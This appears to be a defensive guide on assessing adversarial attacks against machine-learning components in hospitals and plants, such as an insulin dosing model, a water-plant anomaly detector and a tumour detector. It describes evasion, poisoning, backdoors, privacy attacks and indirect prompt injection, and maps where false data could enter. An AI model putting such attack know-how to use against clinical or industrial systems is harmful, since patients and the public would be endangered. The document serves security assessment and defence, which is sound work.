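# Assessing adversarial attacks on machine-learning components in clinical and industrial systems

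## Machine-learning components in hospitals and plants, and what an assessment of them is

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software that derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Hospitals use it to read scans and suggest doses. Factories and utilities use it to inspect products and monitor processes for faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, keeps a public list of devices that contain artificial intelligence. The list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

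An ML component is the learned part of a clinical or industrial system, together with the code that feeds it and uses its output. It can fail by accident or because someone attacks it. An attacker may not need to break into a computer, because a slightly changed input or a few corrupted training records can be enough. An assessor looks for weaknesses that allow such attacks, rates them, and reassesses the system when it changes.

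### How a model comes into use

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. In supervised learning, developers gather examples, each an input x with a label y (a chest scan, say, and a radiologist's diagnosis). A training algorithm then searches for the parameters θ that make the average error as small as it can:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction for the i-th of n examples, and the loss L grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and the algorithm learns what the data usually look like.

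A model has to pass a test before anyone relies on it. *Annex 22* describes this test in detail for medicine factories. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which brings together medicines inspectorates from many countries, published the annex for consultation in July 2025. It was still a draft on 17 November 2026, when the trade outlet Pharmaceutical Online published an article on its human oversight requirements. Under the draft, a training dataset sets the model's parameters, a validation dataset guides choices during development, and a test dataset is withheld until the end. If a manufacturer splits the test data off from a common pool, the people who build the model should never have had access to that data. The pass mark has to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces.

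That test is demanding, but a model can pass it and still be easy to fool, because the test data represent what the process produces, including rare variations, while an attacker supplies inputs the process would never produce by itself. The draft asks manufacturers to detect unauthorised changes to a finished model, but it does not require testing the model on deliberately altered inputs.

The tested model then becomes part of a computerised system, meaning the software, hardware, people and procedures that together perform a regulated task such as releasing a batch of medicine. A model that spots cracked tablets works alongside a camera, a lamp, the code that crops the picture, an arm that pushes tablets off the belt and an operator who reads the reject count. If the lamp dims, the model's inputs change even though the model is the same. PIC/S gives lighting as an example, and asks manufacturers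 to monitor for such changes and for drift in the input data. Manufacturers should also consider a retest after any change to the model, the system or the process around it. Under the draft revision of the companion rules on computerised systems, which Part 11 Solutions reproduces in *EU Draft Annex 11*, the whole system should stay in a validated state for as long as it is in use.

The draft Annex 22 covers only static models, whose parameters no longer change, and would exclude models that keep learning during use from critical applications. It would not bind a waterworks, and industrial practice differs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that operators often retrain the detectors that guard industrial control systems on data from the running plant, because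 its signals drift over time. Anyone who can manipulate those data can therefore influence how the detector behaves. A plant could freeze each retrained version and test it before use, which would meet the spirit of the draft, but each retraining would produce a new model that the previous assessment did not cover.

### An insulin dose and a water plant

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood glucose management system. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, for instance every five minutes. A model combines the readings with the patient's physiological characteristics to predict the insulin dose, which an automatic pump delivers or the patient injects by hand. The readings pass through several devices before they reach the model, and an attacker might reach any of them. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, while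 too little leaves it high, which harms the patient more slowly. A false reading can lead to either error even when the model works correctly, because the model can compute the right dose for a glucose level that the patient does not have.

The industrial example is an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when behaviour departs from it. It monitors the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down but working purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant treats about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing and reverse osmosis. Much of the research on such detectors uses data recorded there in 2015, which contain normal operation followed by 41 controlled attacks, as *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes. *SRLR* (2025) reports that the data cover 51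 sensors and actuators over seven normal days and four days with attacks, with about 12% of the test points under attack.

Unsupervised deep learning is the standard baseline on this testbed and similar ones, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026). The detector in *PhaseNet++* (2026), for example, learns patterns from normal data only. It then gives each short window of the plant's readings a score that rises as the readings depart from those patterns. An alarm goes off when a score exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data. If the validation data are normal and the plant keeps behaving the same way, about one normal window in a hundred will set off an alarm.

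This detector does not control any valves, so a wrong output causes harm through the operators who rely on it. If it misses an attack, they may let a tank overflow or a chemical overdose continue. Constant false alarms may lead them to shut down a plant that is working normally or to start ignoring the detector.

### What an attacker wants, can reach and knows

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. To make a threat model, an assessor writes down the goal, access and knowledge of one particular attacker.

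An attacker may aim to break availability, so that users cannot get timely and reliable outputs; to violate integrity, so that the outputs serve the attacker; or to compromise privacy by learning about the training data or the model. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around restrictions that the owner placed on the system. The attacker's access, which Vassilev and colleagues call capability, may mean control over the training data (with or without its labels), the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use. It may also mean only the ability to send queries and read the answers.

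A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box knowledge is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Knowledge of a model is distinct from access to the system, since a person with a leaked copy of the insulin model may know every parameter and still have no means of altering a glucose reading.

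Evasion alters an input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong output, often by a change too small for a person to notice. The attacker leaves θ unchanged and looks for a nearby x that makes the loss large. Poisoning alters the training data or the training process so that training produces a bad θ. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker therefore usually needs to influence both the training and the inputs during use, and an ordinary acceptance test is likely to miss the backdoor because the test contains no trigger.

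Privacy attacks extract information and can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's outputs to work out whether a given patient's record was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of the model by querying it.

Language models receive their instructions and the material they process as a single stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in that material and the model follows them. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them in a document or web page that the model later retrieves. For now, prompt injection probably matters most outside authorised medical devices and critical manufacturing applications. The Medical Futurist found no authorised device that used generative AI or a language model as of September 2026, and the draft Annex 22 would bar both from critical applications.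 That could change, since the FDA has issued a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI.

NIST gives each attack class an identifier, which is useful in reports. It plans to revise the taxonomy every year, so an assessor should record the edition used. A lesser reason for care is that in June 2025 NIST reported an error on page x of Vassilev and colleagues, where the index of identifiers begins.

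### Scans, assessments, tests and reviews

A hospital that orders one kind of security examination can easily receive another, because people use the names loosely. The surest way to tell the kinds apart is to compare their inputs and outputs.

A vulnerability scan is the most automated kind of assessment. A tool identifies the software on each machine in a range of network addresses and checks it against a database of known weaknesses. It then lists outdated versions, missing patches and faulty settings, and assigns each a risk level. NIST, in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), warns that scanners report many weaknesses that do not exist, and that they rate each weakness alone, although several minor ones can combine into a serious one. It adds that some network scans can crash older systems, which is a concern in a plant with old controllers. A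 scan may well find an outdated software library that the insulin model relies on, but it will not detect that the model overdoses after a certain sequence of readings, because no database lists that fault.

A vulnerability assessment draws on design documents, the threat model, scan results and the results of tests on the model itself, and it produces a rated list of weaknesses. Under NIST's glossary definition, it should also provide evidence on whether a proposed safeguard is likely to work and whether it does work once in place.

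For a penetration test, the client supplies an authorisation and a scope, and sometimes design documents and source code. The testers try to defeat the system's defences, and in most tests they look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one, as NIST's *penetration testing* entry explains. They report an attack path they have demonstrated, or a record of failed attempts, which shows only that these testers did not get through in the time they had.

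A red team exercise starts from an objective, such as getting a bad batch past release, and pursues it under real-world conditions. NIST's *red team exercise* entry makes the organisation's mission the target, so the exercise can also test staff and their procedures. The NIST control text that ATO Pathways reproduces allows for deceptive emails and telephone calls, and contrasts the exercise with penetration testing, which may happen mostly in a laboratory. The team then reports how well the whole organisation detected and resisted the attack. "Red teaming" has a looser meaning in AI. Vassilev and colleagues define it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. A week of typing hostile questions into a chatbot would meet that definition but not the older one, so the contract should state which kind of exercise the client is buying.

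In a periodic review, the reviewer examines the records since the last review, including changes, incidents, monitoring results and earlier assessments, and documents a decision on whether the system is still fit for its purpose. The reviewer does not attack the system. The PIC/S draft of Annex 11 covers periodic review and security in separate sections. ProPharma, a consultancy, reads the draft as requiring companies to justify how often they review a system based on risk, and to hold a final review when they retire it.

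### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 windows of data from a water plant. Attacks affect 120 of them, about the same share as in the SWaT test data, and about 1% of the normal windows trigger false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Normal | 9 | 871 | 880 |

The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the detector misses, here 30/120, or 25%. Recall is the share it catches, 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 90/99, or about 91%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.82 here. Accuracy would be 96%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 88%, so accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare.

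F1 has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of cases in the test. If the same detector runs in a plant where attacks take up one window in a thousand, then in 100,000 windows it catches 75 of the 100 attack windows and raises about 1,020 false alarms. Precision falls to about 7% and F1 to about 0.13, while the false-negative rate is still 25%. An F1 score from a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to what an operator will see when attacks are rare.

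The scoring rule also affects reported results. Some researchers use point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching a whole attack if it flags any part of it. If a detector flags one reading in an attack that lasts 100 readings, its recall is 1% without the adjustment and 100% with it. *PhaseNet++* does not use point adjustment, so its scores are not comparable with adjusted ones.

All of these figures are calculated at a single alarm threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of normal cases wrongly flagged as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal cases score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the attack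 scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss most attacks if its threshold is set too high.

The insulin model outputs a number rather than an alarm, so a clinician has to decide how large a dosing error counts as a wrong output before any of these measures apply to it.

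### The order of work

The assessor maps the possible routes of attack, chooses which attackers to consider, tests the system, rates the findings, fixes the problems and repeats the process. Mapping comes first because the assessor can only test routes that someone has noticed. Choosing attackers means specifying their goals, access and knowledge. For evasion attacks, it also means setting the perturbation budget ε, the largest change to an input that the test allows. Without this limit, a test means little, because almost any model fails if the tester can replace the entire input.

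Testing produces rates and counts, and rating uses the consequences of a failure to turn them into a measure of risk. A 25% false-negative rate is less serious in a detector backed by an attentive operator and separate safety interlocks than in one where nothing else would catch the fault. The plant or the manufacturer usually makes the fix, and the assessor repeats the failed tests to see whether it worked. In practice, the steps may have to be repeated from the start if a test reveals a data feed that was missing from the map.

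Assessments need to be repeated, partly because models get new training data and plants get new sensors. Another reason is that, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, widely used ML algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that support much of modern cryptography. Most defences are in use because they have appeared to work so far, and a new attack can defeat one even if the system it protects has not changed.

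## How attacks on a trained model differ from conventional IT attacks

A conventional attack on a computer system usually exploits an identifiable mistake, such as code that fails to check its input or a port left open to the internet. An attack on a trained model can succeed without any such mistake, because the model can compute its output correctly from its parameters and still give a wrong result for some inputs. This difference affects what evidence an attack leaves and what the owner can do afterwards.

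### Code, learned functions and the way in

SQL injection, for example, exploits a flaw in code. Applications query databases in SQL, and some insert whatever a visitor types into a web form directly into the query. A visitor can then make the database run a fragment of SQL by typing it into the form. The flaw is in the lines that insert the text, and a programmer can find them by reading the code.

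Nobody can find a tumour detector's weak spots by reading its parameters. Training spreads the boundary between suspicious and harmless scans across all of them, often millions, and their values do not show where that boundary is wrong. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) about AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor or drive physical processes. The guidance lists poor explainability as a risk, because operators who cannot follow how a model reached its output have trouble diagnosing and correcting its errors.

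A conventional intruder typically has to cross a boundary that the owner has set, for instance with a stolen password. An evasion attack can use a channel that the owner built on purpose. A tumour detector has to accept scans, so someone who controls the contents of a legitimate scan may need no other access. SQL injection partly blurs this distinction because it also uses a permitted channel, the web form. However, SQL injection makes the database carry out a command that the visitor had no right to give, whereas the tumour detector under attack still only scores scans, as the hospital authorised it to do.

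Logs are less help after an attack on a model than after a conventional intrusion. An intruder who encrypts a server tends to leave odd logins, an unfamiliar program and thousands of changed files. After an evasion attack, the log may show one scan received and one score returned, much like the entries around it. To investigate later, the hospital would need the exact input, the model version and the score, which ordinary security logs often leave out. For language models, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the full input and output. It also recommends watching for failed calls to the model's tools, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. But an attacker with a private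 copy of a tumour detector can practise on it, so the hospital's log would contain only the attempt that worked.

### Failure rates and repairs

An exploit for one software version generally works on every machine with that version and the same settings, although some exploits depend on timing and sometimes fail. A fixed image classifier normally returns the same score for the same file, so a scan that fools it once will keep fooling it, but the method that produced that scan may fail on another patient's scan. Language models can vary even on identical input because, as CISA notes, their engineers usually build in some randomness.

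A tester therefore has to report a rate, and a short test can miss a real weakness. Suppose a language model follows a hidden instruction in 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^50), while an attacker who can try 500 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Repairs differ more sharply. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they process instructions and data as one stream of text. Training a model to prioritise its owner's instructions, or marking which text is data, makes injection less likely to succeed but does not truly separate the two. He concludes that prompt injection may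 never be fully fixable, and that language models may be unsuitable for systems whose owners cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Apostol Vassilev of NIST has since published a proof that supports part of this. It extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to the guardrails that restrict what an AI system will do, and shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST explained in June 2026 that the proof does not show attackers how to find such a prompt, and Vassilev thinks defenders can still make the search prohibitively expensive if they keep testing and updating. The proof covers only prompts and guardrails, so it does not settle how far developers can harden a tumour detector against small changes to a scan.

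Retraining is usually the closest equivalent to a software patch for the tumour detector. A supplier can often confine a software patch to a few lines of code, but retraining can also change the model's scores on ordinary scans, so the hospital has to repeat its acceptance test. The hospital may prefer to keep the existing model and add safeguards around it, such as restricting who can submit scans or having a radiologist read every scan regardless of its score.

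### A tumour missed in two ways

In a constructed example, a hospital keeps chest scans in a central image archive. A model scores each new scan from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer. Radiologists read the high-scoring scans first and look at the low-scoring ones later and more quickly. One patient has a small tumour that has doubled in size over the past year.

In a conventional attack on a hospital, for example, a clerk enters a password on a fake login page. The attacker uses the password to get into the network, reaches the image archive through an unpatched flaw and encrypts the scans. Staff know within minutes that something is wrong, because no images open and a ransom note appears. The hospital keeps scanning patients, but a radiologist cannot compare a patient's new scan with last year's, so the radiologist does not see that a spot has grown and reports it as probably harmless.

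In the attack on the model, someone changes the new scan's pixel values by amounts too small to see. The tumour is still visible, but the score drops from 0.91 to 0.07. The scan goes to the back of the queue, and a hurried radiologist who has seen the low score agrees with it. The attacker might make the change inside the archive, or at an outside clinic before the scan reaches the hospital. The location greatly affects the hospital's chances of noticing.

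| Control | Ransomware on the archive | Scan altered inside the archive | Scan altered before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware protection | May stop the encrypting program | Helps only if the attacker runs a recognisable tool | Finds nothing, since the file contains only an image |
| Vulnerability scan | Can reveal the unpatched flaw | Can reveal a flaw the attacker used to get in | Does not bear on the alteration |
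| Access log | Contains odd logins and mass file changes | Contains one change to one scan | Contains a normal delivery from a known sender |
| Integrity check on the file | Fails for every encrypted image | Fails if the hospital recorded the original's checksum | Passes if the clinic signed the file after the change |
| Backup | Restores the images | May contain the original for comparison | Contains only the altered scan |
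| Radiologist's independent reading | Works without the earlier scan until staff restore it | Can catch the tumour | Can catch the tumour |

Having the scanner sign each scan at the moment of imaging would close much of the gap in the last column, provided that the hospital checks the signature and the attacker had no control over the scanner. Without a signature, the only control in the table that works against a scan altered before arrival is a clinical one, and it works only if the radiologist reads the scan without relying on the score.

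Some of the weaknesses in this example exist for good reasons. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven explained to Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that ward workstations often stay logged in for a whole shift. Hospitals also allow "break-glass" access to records in an emergency and audit it afterwards, because a clinician must never be locked out when a life is at stake. An intruder at an unattended workstation may benefit from the same arrangements, whether they plan to encrypt the archive or alter one scan.

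The attacker could also erase the tumour from the scan. The model and the radiologist would then both read the altered image correctly, and the failure would be ordinary data tampering, not a weakness in the model. An assessor who finds that someone can alter scans should therefore record both this risk and the risk of a subtle change that fools only the model. Better integrity checks address both, but a more robust model addresses only the subtle change.

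### Why version-based scanners overlook the model

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. It is meant to let different parties be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability (CVE Program, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, 2024). An entry describes the flaw and usually gives the affected product and versions, which a vulnerability scanner can compare with the installed software.

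Patching can work for an AI product when the supplier can fix the flaw in the application around the model. GCVE's *CWE 1427* page reproduces an entry for GitLab, a software development platform, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The entry gives exact version ranges, so an administrator running 17.6.4 knows to install 17.6.5.

An entry for the tumour detector's sensitivity to tiny changes would have no such boundary. The weakness probably did not begin with a particular release, competing detectors probably share it to some degree, and there may be no corrected version to install. Version numbers can also mislead, because two hospitals might run the same software release with different parameters after local retraining. If the supplier hosts the model, its behaviour might change without the hospital installing anything.

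NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for leaving such weaknesses out of the catalogue. The company, which supplies both models and the software that runs them, would ask whether a model has failed its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an entry to help users fix it. It argues that evasion, membership inference and model extraction meet neither condition, since any model with unrestricted access is open to them. It makes a possible exception for a deliberate backdoor, because people can track the poisoned model file as a distinct object. A scanner could in principle recognise such a file by its checksum.

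NVIDIA's argument about the catalogue is persuasive, but its view that the application is at fault for not detecting or limiting adversarial queries fits the tumour example less well. Those defences are reasonable against someone who sends thousands of queries to copy a model, but the altered scan is a single query from a legitimate sender, so an application that counts or limits queries would let it through.

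Suppliers' own rules exclude further problems from CVE records. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which have separate reporting channels. A clean vulnerability scan of a system built on a hosted model is therefore little evidence that the model is secure. Matching software to CVE records is imperfect for ordinary products as well. Participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July said that inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to tell which products a flaw affects.

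### What the catalogues did in 2025 and 2026

The CVE Program set up an AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, a security vendor's blog post. The group asked its members which cases should get an identifier, and in January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had a draft playbook for suppliers of AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position.

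Much of the CVE Program's AI work in 2026 dealt with the large volume of reports from AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover in certain software. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for six months before a formal review and requires a human to validate the findings. Hospitals and plants can therefore expect more entries for the libraries around their models, but the pilot does not improve how the catalogue describes weaknesses in the models themselves.

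A sister catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), suits models better because it lists kinds of weakness rather than individual flaws in products. Version 4.20, released in April 2026, added a view of the entries most relevant to AI, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. It contains 17 weaknesses, only four of which are specific to AI/ML. Three concern generative AI. The fourth, CWE-1039, covers products that fail to detect or handle inputs altered so that the product misidentifies them, so an assessor can cite it for the tumour detector. None of the four is specific to poisoned training data or membership inference. Version 5.0 followed in October 2026, and CWE's *News & Events* (2026) describes a new way to record the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises or becomes detectable.

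*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used cooperating language-model agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025, and found that about 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software supply chain for AI. The rest, about 0.52% of all entries, involved adversarial attacks of the kinds in NIST's taxonomy. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Fewer than 0.1% had a CVE identifier. That figure overstates the gap in CVE coverage, because a discussion is not a confirmed vulnerability and several may concern the same one. It is still a good reason not to treat a CVE search as a survey of known problems in a model.

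By late November 2026, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE) page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, listed 32 vulnerabilities under prompt injection. But there is still no agreed classification scheme for the whole field. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reviews several schemes proposed by security organisations and companies and finds them incomplete or inconsistent. An assessor will probably have to cite a NIST attack identifier and a CWE entry where they exist, and describe the weakness in words where they do not.

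### The ordinary weakness that comes first

Many attacks on models begin with a conventional one. To send the insulin model a false glucose reading, an attacker has to get into the path between the sensor and the model, perhaps over a wireless link that lacks encryption and authentication. To poison a detector that a water plant retrains on its own data, the attacker may need write access to the plant's data store. If the plant closes that access, it blocks the attack without changing the model. CISA and its partners tell plant operators that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems.

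*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out that conventional vulnerabilities can give attackers a way into AI systems, and that weaknesses in the AI can make a conventional breach more damaging. The tumour example shows both effects. Someone with write access to the archive could delete the scan, but staff would probably notice when the radiologist went to read it. Because the model is sensitive to changes in the image, the same person could instead alter the scan to cause a missed diagnosis while leaving it looking normal. An assessor who rated the write access only as a risk to stored files would underestimate the danger.

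Conventional flaws can also be the more serious problem in an AI product. In a talk listed under SANS's *SEC536*, a session on testing AI systems, Julie Davila, who leads product security at GitLab, describes two critical flaws her team found in the company's AI agent platform. The flaws allowed an attacker to run code on the platform remotely. Both were in the software that connected its parts, and neither involved prompt injection.

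### Is AI security a separate discipline?

Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA argued in an August 2023 post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, that "AI is a type of software system." They think its makers should begin with the security practices that other software engineers already follow. They argue that AI developers have skipped many of these practices and that attackers already know how to exploit the gaps. An attacker can change a model's output by compromising the computer it runs on, so weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Spring was still making this case in April 2026, when the programme of VulnCon, a vulnerability conference, listed his talk "AI Systems Are Software Systems."

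The catalogues offer some support for this. CWE's maintainers observe that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software, and Maugeri's two-to-one ratio is consistent with that. But the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because if those who assign CVE identifiers tend to exclude weaknesses in the models themselves, a count of CVE entries will include few of them, however common they are.

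The opposing view is that some failures remain even when every conventional control works. Lai and Spring concede that inputs designed to force a misclassification differ in practice from ordinary failures of input checking, even if the two are similar in concept. David C goes further on language models, warning that developers who treat prompt injection as another SQL injection will choose the wrong defences. The two sides therefore disagree less than it may appear from their slogans, and mostly about what to fix first.

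In the tumour example, the software view fully explains the ransomware. It also works well for the scan altered inside the archive, where tighter write permissions and an integrity check would probably have prevented or exposed the harm. It does not adequately address the scan that the attacker altered at the outside clinic before anyone signed it. In that case, the score is wrong even though the sender is genuine, the file is intact and the software is fully patched. Testing the model with altered scans could have warned the hospital about this weakness, which a vulnerability scan would not have detected.

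Even so, Lai and Spring could fairly reply that an attacker at the clinic doesn't need a subtle change. Painting out the tumour would deceive the radiologist as well as the model, and requires no knowledge of the model. A subtle change is more attractive when software acts on the score and nobody looks at the image, or when the attacker wants the image to pass a later inspection. Specialist testing is therefore most justified where a hospital or plant lets a model decide by itself, and less so where a person independently checks the same evidence.

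Specialists in the two fields also tend to test different things. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, so that one team attacks the model and everything around it. It cites a literature review in which cyber red teams covered more stages of an exercise than AI red teams did, but none of the reviewed papers described a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. Companies rarely publish their penetration tests, so the review may understate what cyber red teams do. A hospital that commissions a penetration test should still name the model in the scope and ask who on the team knows how to attack it.

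## Mapping everything that can reach the model

A hospital can include a model in the scope of a test only if it knows the model exists. The assessor therefore starts by listing every ML component on the site, then traces where each one's inputs come from and what happens to its output.

### Finding the components

Many healthcare organisations work from incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council, a US industry body, adds that vendors do not report some AI-specific risks, such as leaks of training data.

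Models also come built into products that were not bought as AI. CISA and its partner agencies note in their December 2025 joint guidance that some plant devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. Devices that never go online also belong on the list. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that it has seen the FDA ask detailed security questions about AI devices whose only connection is a single USB port.

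Purchase records are a reasonable place to start, but a product's name may not reveal that it contains a model. Assessors can also ask staff which screens show a score, ranking, forecast or recommended setting, and then ask the vendor how the product calculates it.

The entry for each component should cover its inputs, its training data, how updates reach it, its configuration and every use of its output. Configuration is easy to overlook, but anyone who can edit the alarm threshold of a water plant's anomaly detector can silence it without touching the model or the sensor data. The uses of the output matter because an error that is harmless in a monthly report may be dangerous when it controls a pump.

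### Bills of materials and questions for vendors

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their suppliers and versions. When a flaw in a software library becomes public, a hospital with SBOMs can search them for that library instead of calling every vendor. In its premarket cybersecurity guidance of February 2026, the FDA notes that manufacturers must submit an SBOM for a "cyber device", broadly one whose software can connect to the internet. It also asks how long each component's supplier will support it. Manufacturers send these documents to the regulator, so a hospital should ask for its own copy.

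A software bill of materials (SBOM) can meet the current baseline and still omit the model. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, by CISA and 17 partner organisations, allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code. Developers usually store a model's parameters in a data file, so a supplier could list the library that runs the model and leave out the model itself. The baseline does require suppliers to say whether a missing detail is unknown to them or withheld. This helps an assessor, because a supplier may release a withheld detail under a confidentiality agreement, while an unknown detail means that the supplier cannot trace that part of its own product.

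The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a fuller list of elements for AI systems, in seven groups. The most useful for mapping are the data flows between components (including calls to outside services), the origin and labelling of each dataset, any earlier model the developers built on, and the model's version, timestamp and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if even one parameter changes.

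The G7 list is voluntary, and in the group's view an AI SBOM is insufficient unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The group considered adding an element for how much a system decides by itself, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out. A hospital could therefore receive a complete AI SBOM for the insulin model and still not know whether a nurse checks the dose before the pump delivers it.

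The assessor has to ask about such things directly. CISA and its partners suggest questions for plant vendors, most of which suit hospitals equally well:

- Which features use AI, and can the operator switch them off?
- Where does the model run, and can it work without constant access to the vendor's cloud?
- Which data leave the site, where does the vendor store them, and does the vendor train models on them?
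- Will the vendor tell customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take a wrong action?

The map also leads the assessor to ask who can change the model or its thresholds, how the customer would find out about a change, and which sensors, phones and pumps the product accepts.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council places vendor evaluation before contract negotiation, which is sensible because a vendor has less reason to answer questions once the hospital has signed. An outside analyst may get no answers at all. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, suggest that such an analyst infer which equipment is compatible with a device from regulatory summaries and product descriptions. They find the device's ML technique much harder to identify, because most manufacturers do not disclose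 it.

### Tracing a glucose reading

In the blood glucose system that Hallajiyan and colleagues describe, a reading travels from the sensor through a phone to a model in the cloud, and the recommended dose comes back through the phone.

| Place on the path | What passes through | How false data could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A glucose measurement | Electromagnetic interference distorts the measurement |
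| Sensor to phone | The reading, by Bluetooth | Someone intercepts and alters the message |
| Phone | Readings and the patient's details | Someone exploits a flaw in the phone's software, or a person types in a wrong value |
| Phone to cloud | Readings and details, over Wi-Fi and the internet | Someone takes over the patient's router |
| Cloud model | Stored history, model file, settings | Someone with access alters any of them |
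| Cloud to phone | The recommended dose | Someone alters the message |
| Phone to pump | The dose command, or a number on a screen | Someone alters the command or connects to the pump directly |

The last two rows describe points after the model. Someone who alters the dose there does not need to fool the model, so making the model more robust would not prevent the attack. Mitra and colleagues cite an example of this risk, a US recall of more than 64,000 insulin pumps over the possibility that an unauthorised person nearby could connect wirelessly and change the settings.

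For each link, the assessor should consider dropped and replayed messages as well as altered ones. The FDA advises manufacturers to treat hospital networks as hostile and to assume that an attacker can do all three. A replayed glucose reading is genuine but old, so it would pass a check for tampering unless the system also checked its age. If an attacker drops readings, the model may calculate a dose from the last one it received.

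One product can need more than one map. Mitra and colleagues mapped the connections of an authorised insulin-dosing app and found that the meter could send readings through the cloud or the patient could type them in. The model could run on the phone or on a server, depending on the setup. When it runs on the phone, some of the internet links in the table disappear and the phone's security matters more.

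Weak links of this kind appear to be common. Mitra and colleagues manually reviewed 15 ML-enabled devices from several medical fields and found that 11 were vulnerable to false data from the equipment around them. The review relied on known vulnerabilities and published attacks on similar models, so it identifies plausible attack routes but does not demonstrate successful attacks on those 11 devices.

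### Working back from harm with STPA-Sec

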